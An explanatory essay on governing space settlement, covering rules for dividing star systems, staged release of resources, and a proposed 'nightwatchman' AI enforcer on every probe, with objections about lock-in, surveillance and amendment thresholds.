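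The United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles, in 2020. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Accords support the use of space resources, but SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* notes that they cover only the civil activities of governments, which leaves out companies and armed forces.

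On 3 November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation declaring the solar system open to settlement by American citizens. Dinner (2026) reports in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* that the proclamation contains no new programmes, money or instructions to agencies. The Outer Space Treaty therefore still applies, but any member can withdraw with a year's notice, so a country about to gain a decisive lead in space could be free of its obligations long before it finished a Dyson swarm.

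### Five ways to divide the stars

Rules for dividing star systems differ in how much they leave open, as well as in who benefits.

| Rule | Who gets the stars | What can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Whoever has the fastest probes | Only what owners choose to sell or give away |
| Auction | Whoever is richest at the time | The same, unless the auction sells leases that end |
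| Equal tradable shares | Everyone at first, then whoever buys | Ownership, if the owner agrees |
| Equal inalienable shares | Everyone on the list | How owners use their shares, but not who owns them |
| Staged release | Whoever the rule at each stage favours | Everything that is still unreleased |

A first-come, first-served rule needs no agreement, so it will apply if people do nothing. It gives permanent ownership to whoever arrives first, even by a small margin, and encourages settlers to use up resources to arrive sooner. An auction avoids this race and raises money that a government could share out equally. But bidders before settlement would have little idea what a galaxy is worth, and the people who were rich at the time of the auction would own most of the galaxies.

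The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, explores tradable shares. In this detailed scenario, which is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, people receive claims to space and may sell them. A reader's comment on *AI 2040* puts each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of everything humanity can reach, which would be two galaxies using Ord's figure of 20 billion reachable galaxies.

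One critic compares this to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. Ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, and most sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled much of the country's industry. The critic thinks the same outcome would be far worse in space, because a galaxy's energy can be turned into years of life. Someone with 1,000 galaxies might live 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

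The reader who commented on *AI 2040* doubts that many people would sell, since there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade them. The world's billionaires together have about $16 trillion, which would pay for ten billion shares at $1,600 each. That could tempt someone who needs medicine today, but hardly anyone whose needs were already met by an AI economy. The Russian outcome is therefore most likely if people can sell while they are still poor, or before they know what they own. The scenario's supplement on space suggests a waiting period before sales, which would help with both problems, though it describes even this as somewhat paternalistic.

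The critic would go further and ban owners from selling shares, pledging them as collateral, or leasing them for thousands of years. The law already forbids people to sell their organs or themselves into slavery. A complete ban would also prevent harmless exchanges, such as Ada and Ben's swap of bright systems for dim ones. A milder rule could let owners exchange one star system for another but not for money.

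Inalienable shares also fix the list of owners, which is a larger drawback. People and AI systems created after the shares were issued would have none, and nobody could give them any. Reserving some shares for newcomers would help, but someone would have to decide how many newcomers to expect and which of them qualified.

The choice of rule can affect behaviour long before anyone reaches a star. If people believe that their wealth when AGI arrives will determine what they own forever, they have reason to take reckless gambles and oppose any safety measure that might delay a payoff. The supplement warns that if people expect resources to be divided by bargaining power, they will compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. The epilogue sets aside 10% of resources for people who acted altruistically, but the critic expects that people would soon learn to fake altruism.

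### Releasing space in stages

A society that allocates space in stages can correct mistakes between them. The critic of *AI 2040* suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years first. A later vote or competition would then assign the next shell, from 1,000 to 2,000 light-years, and so on outwards. The Milky Way's disc is about 100,000 light-years across, so even if the first allocation turned out badly, it would cover only about 1/2,500 of the disc's area.

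The critic gives no timetable, but how much of the affectable universe is lost depends heavily on it. If one shell were opened every 1,000 years, the shells would take 9 to 10 billion years to reach galaxies that are now between 9 and 10 billion light-years away. By then, cosmic expansion would have carried everything beyond those galaxies out of reach, and about four fifths of the affectable universe would be lost. Opening one shell a year would lose only about 0.3%.

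The scenario's supplement describes a different schedule, with 10% of resources released immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. If each later release took ten times as long as the one before, the final 10% would become available after 10 billion years. Some of it would still be reachable, but only if the earlier stages had used up the distant galaxies and left the near ones for last.

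Expanding outward from home in shells is therefore the wrong order for preserving territory, although it helps people learn, because they can observe nearby colonies and correct them. To do both, people could send custodians to the distant galaxies early, with orders to hold the galaxies until a message assigned them to someone. If the custodians travelled at 99% of light speed, even the farthest could receive a message sent 165 million years after launch. The senders would have to trust the custodians to give the galaxies up.

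A reader of Forethought's work suggests starting within the solar system by raising everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what goes wrong, and then doing it again. Going from humanity's present power use to the Sun's full output would take about 13 such steps, so people could learn a lot before anyone left. Like equal votes, staged releases of resources would reward people for copying themselves before the next release.

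### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's nightwatchman, proposed in August 2026, would govern settlers after they had left. Defence dominance would stop colonies from conquering one another, but a single colony could still harm its own inhabitants or all the other colonies. Forethought is concerned that settlers might waste entire star systems in a race for territory, create suffering on a vast scale that nobody outside could stop, or find a way to destroy everything within reach.

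Vacuum decay is the best-known way this could happen. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If someone pushed a small region into a lower one, the change could spread at the speed of light and destroy all the matter it met. Nobody could detect it before it arrived, so neither defence nor the threat of punishment would help. Forethought cites Damon Binder's argument that there is about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger this deliberately, even at technological maturity.

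With enough colonies, even an accident that is very unlikely at any one of them becomes a serious danger. Suppose that 100 billion star systems each have a 1 in a billion chance of ever triggering vacuum decay. On average, 100 of them would trigger it, and one would be enough to destroy the galaxy. To keep the risk for the whole galaxy at 1%, the chance for each system would have to be 1 in 10 trillion.

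The proposal works like this:

1. Before any launch, people agree on a short universal code and a design for the AI that will enforce it. They might wait until they are close to technological maturity, when they will know which dangers are physically possible.
2. Every probe carries a copy of this AI. Slow probes and those without self-copying machinery might be exempt, but nobody yet knows where to draw the line.
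3. At its destination, the nightwatchman keeps enough power to defeat anyone else in the system. It monitors heavy industry and computing, and makes sure that any new superintelligence is either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it.
4. No probe may leave without a copy of the nightwatchman, and none may break the rules against wasteful racing.
5. The nightwatchman prevents whatever the code forbids and otherwise lets settlers govern themselves. It may also enforce contracts between distant parties and collect taxes for shared purposes, such as defence against aliens.
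6. If a legitimate authority changes the code, each nightwatchman changes its policies when the message arrives.

The scheme can cover every colony because it controls departures. If the first settlements have a nightwatchman and no probe leaves without one, then all later settlements have one too. If even one probe escaped, it might outrun any nightwatchman sent after it, and none of the colonies descended from it would be under control.

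Every star system needs its own enforcer because messages between systems take so long. Forethought quotes Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, as between England and Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long.

### Objections to the nightwatchman

Forethought calls the proposal a lock-in event and says that locking in the wrong policy would be bad. No government in history has been able to fix its laws forever, and the proposal would create one that could. The argument for it is that it comes close to the least lock-in that would still avoid catastrophe, since the alternatives considered would give up either diversity or freedom. The proposal still calls for settling the code only after careful reflection, which again raises the problem of who would enforce the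 wait.

Forethought also finds it hard to choose between identical and varied nightwatchmen, because a single flawed nightwatchman could let its star system destroy all the others.

Even if the nightwatchman AI never made a mistake, it might have to monitor every large factory in a star system, which would violate some people's conceptions of freedom and privacy. Forethought replies that surveillance can be strict for universe-destroying technology and lax for minor matters such as unpaid taxes.

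Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off when all reachable systems have settlers and the galaxies have lost contact, to limit how long the surveillance lasts. One galaxy could then destroy itself without harming distant ones. Ord expects the galaxies to lose contact in about 150 billion years. Forethought thinks most lives might come after that, in which case only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance.

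The expiry date would give less protection than it first appears to. Galaxies within the Local Group will never lose contact, so a colony in Andromeda could still destroy the Milky Way after the nightwatchmen had gone. Forethought also accepts that expiry would not prevent suffering. If most lives come later, most potential victims of a cruel regime would live after the nightwatchmen had switched themselves off.

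Forethought supports the plan only if someone can guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce just the narrow code, and would probably oppose it otherwise. Surveillance designed to catch terrorists can also catch political opponents, so Forethought would not trust any present government with this power. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI that is provably secure and has a precisely limited task.

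A proof could show that software follows its specification, but not that the specification means what its writers intended. The supplement to *AI 2040* bans slavery and torture everywhere in space, but acknowledges that it might take a superintelligence to work out exactly what those bans cover, including which experiences count as bad. A nightwatchman that met unfamiliar minds would have to work out how its rules apply to cases they weren't written for, as de Blanc's agent did when its corridor gained a fifth cell.

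A narrow code would also allow a lot of local lock-in, such as believers making their own faith permanent. In a comment on *AI 2040*, one participant suggests a rule against permanent commitments by anyone who does not understand what they are giving up. But a nightwatchman would have to examine minds as well as factories to enforce such a rule.

A right to leave would be less intrusive. Salter argues that privately run settlements would have to govern well because unhappy residents could move elsewhere, although he notes that this pressure would be weaker while there are few settlements. A human settler could hardly move to another star, but a digital one could travel as a radio signal if a colony at the other end agreed to run it. The nightwatchman would only have to keep the transmitter available. This would not help people whose designers had made them content to stay.

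### Rules that are too hard or too easy to change

A simple voting model can help decide how hard a universal code should be to amend. Suppose nine independent councils vote once a century on one good amendment and one harmful one. Each council has an 80% chance of supporting the good amendment and a 20% chance of being fooled into supporting the harmful one. A harmful amendment needs to pass only once, because it can abolish later votes.

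| Councils that must agree | Chance that a good amendment passes in one vote | Chance that a harmful one passes at least once in 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 86% |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 26% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 3% |
| 8 of 9 | 44% | 0.2% |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | 0.005% |

On these assumptions, a simple majority works well for any one vote, but a rule that lenient makes permanent damage likely over 10,000 years. A strict rule such as unanimity only delays improvements. A good amendment then takes seven or eight attempts on average, or about 750 years, which is a short time for a civilisation that expects to last billions.

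The result changes if a council's mistakes are permanent. If one council's members benefit from an unjust rule, or their designers made them approve of it, they will vote against reform every time, and under unanimity the rule will never change. A threshold of seven would still allow reform if two councils always refused. But if two councils always supported harmful amendments, the chance of one passing within 100 votes would rise from 3% to 37%. No threshold protects fully against both kinds of failure, so keeping the councils independent and able to change their minds matters more than finding the perfect threshold.

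Some rules can be made harder to change than others. The space lawyer Steer, in *Why current space race could turn fatal*, proposes treating the Outer Space Treaty as a constitution, with broad principles that endure and detailed regulations that are easier to change. A code for settlers could similarly make its ban on torture almost impossible to repeal but let later generations update the list of beings it protects. Whoever controlled the list could then get around the ban by removing beings from it. To prevent this, the code could make it easy to add beings and very hard to remove them, although a mistaken addition would then be difficult to undo.

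Distance makes every amendment slow. In a federation that extends 1,000 light-years from its capital, a proposal takes 1,000 years to reach the outermost colonies, their votes take 1,000 years to return, and the result takes another 1,000 to reach them. While the result travels, colonies near the capital would follow the new rule and those at the edge the old one. Nightwatchmen in the most distant galaxies would never hear of later amendments. Forethought hopes that few amendments will be needed, because scientists will probably have discovered the main physical dangers before anyone leaves the solar system, but moral discoveries might take much longer.

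An expiry date lets a rule end without an amendment, but someone has to decide what happens when the date arrives. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. If a rule continues unless people vote to end it, those who benefit can keep it by blocking the vote. Requiring a vote to renew it instead lets a small group demand concessions by threatening to let it lapse. A ban on early launches should probably lapse in parts, so that failure to agree opens only a few nearby star systems.

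### The least that would have to be fixed

A society that allowed every change would allow a change to permanent dictatorship. Anyone who wants to protect later choices therefore has to block some changes for as long as somebody might make them. How much this locks in depends on the danger being guarded against.

A temporary ban on launches, imposed before the first one, might be enough to keep later change possible. It leaves open what happens after it ends, provided that the enforcer gives up its power. If a night-watchman stopped launches for 50 years and then could not be removed, it would lock in far more than its designers intended.

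After launch, much depends on whether physics lets colonies destroy each other or defend themselves. If no colony can destroy the others and each can defend itself, the worst a colony can do is mistreat its own inhabitants and waste its own resources, so the founders could accept an enforcer that sometimes failed. With 100 billion star systems and one failure in a million, 100,000 systems would go badly wrong. That would be a terrible number of victims, but the other 99.9999% of systems would be unaffected. The founders could limit the rules in each system to a right to leave and a ban on extreme cruelty, and could vary the enforcers so that they did not all fail together.

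If vacuum decay or something like it is possible, a single colony could destroy all the others. Every colony would then need an enforcer that nobody could defeat, and founders would have to permanently ban at least the dangerous technology and any probe that left without an enforcer. Physicists might be able to find out whether such a disaster is possible without leaving the solar system. If they could show that no colony can destroy the rest, founders would have much less reason to send out an unchallengeable AI that they could never recall.
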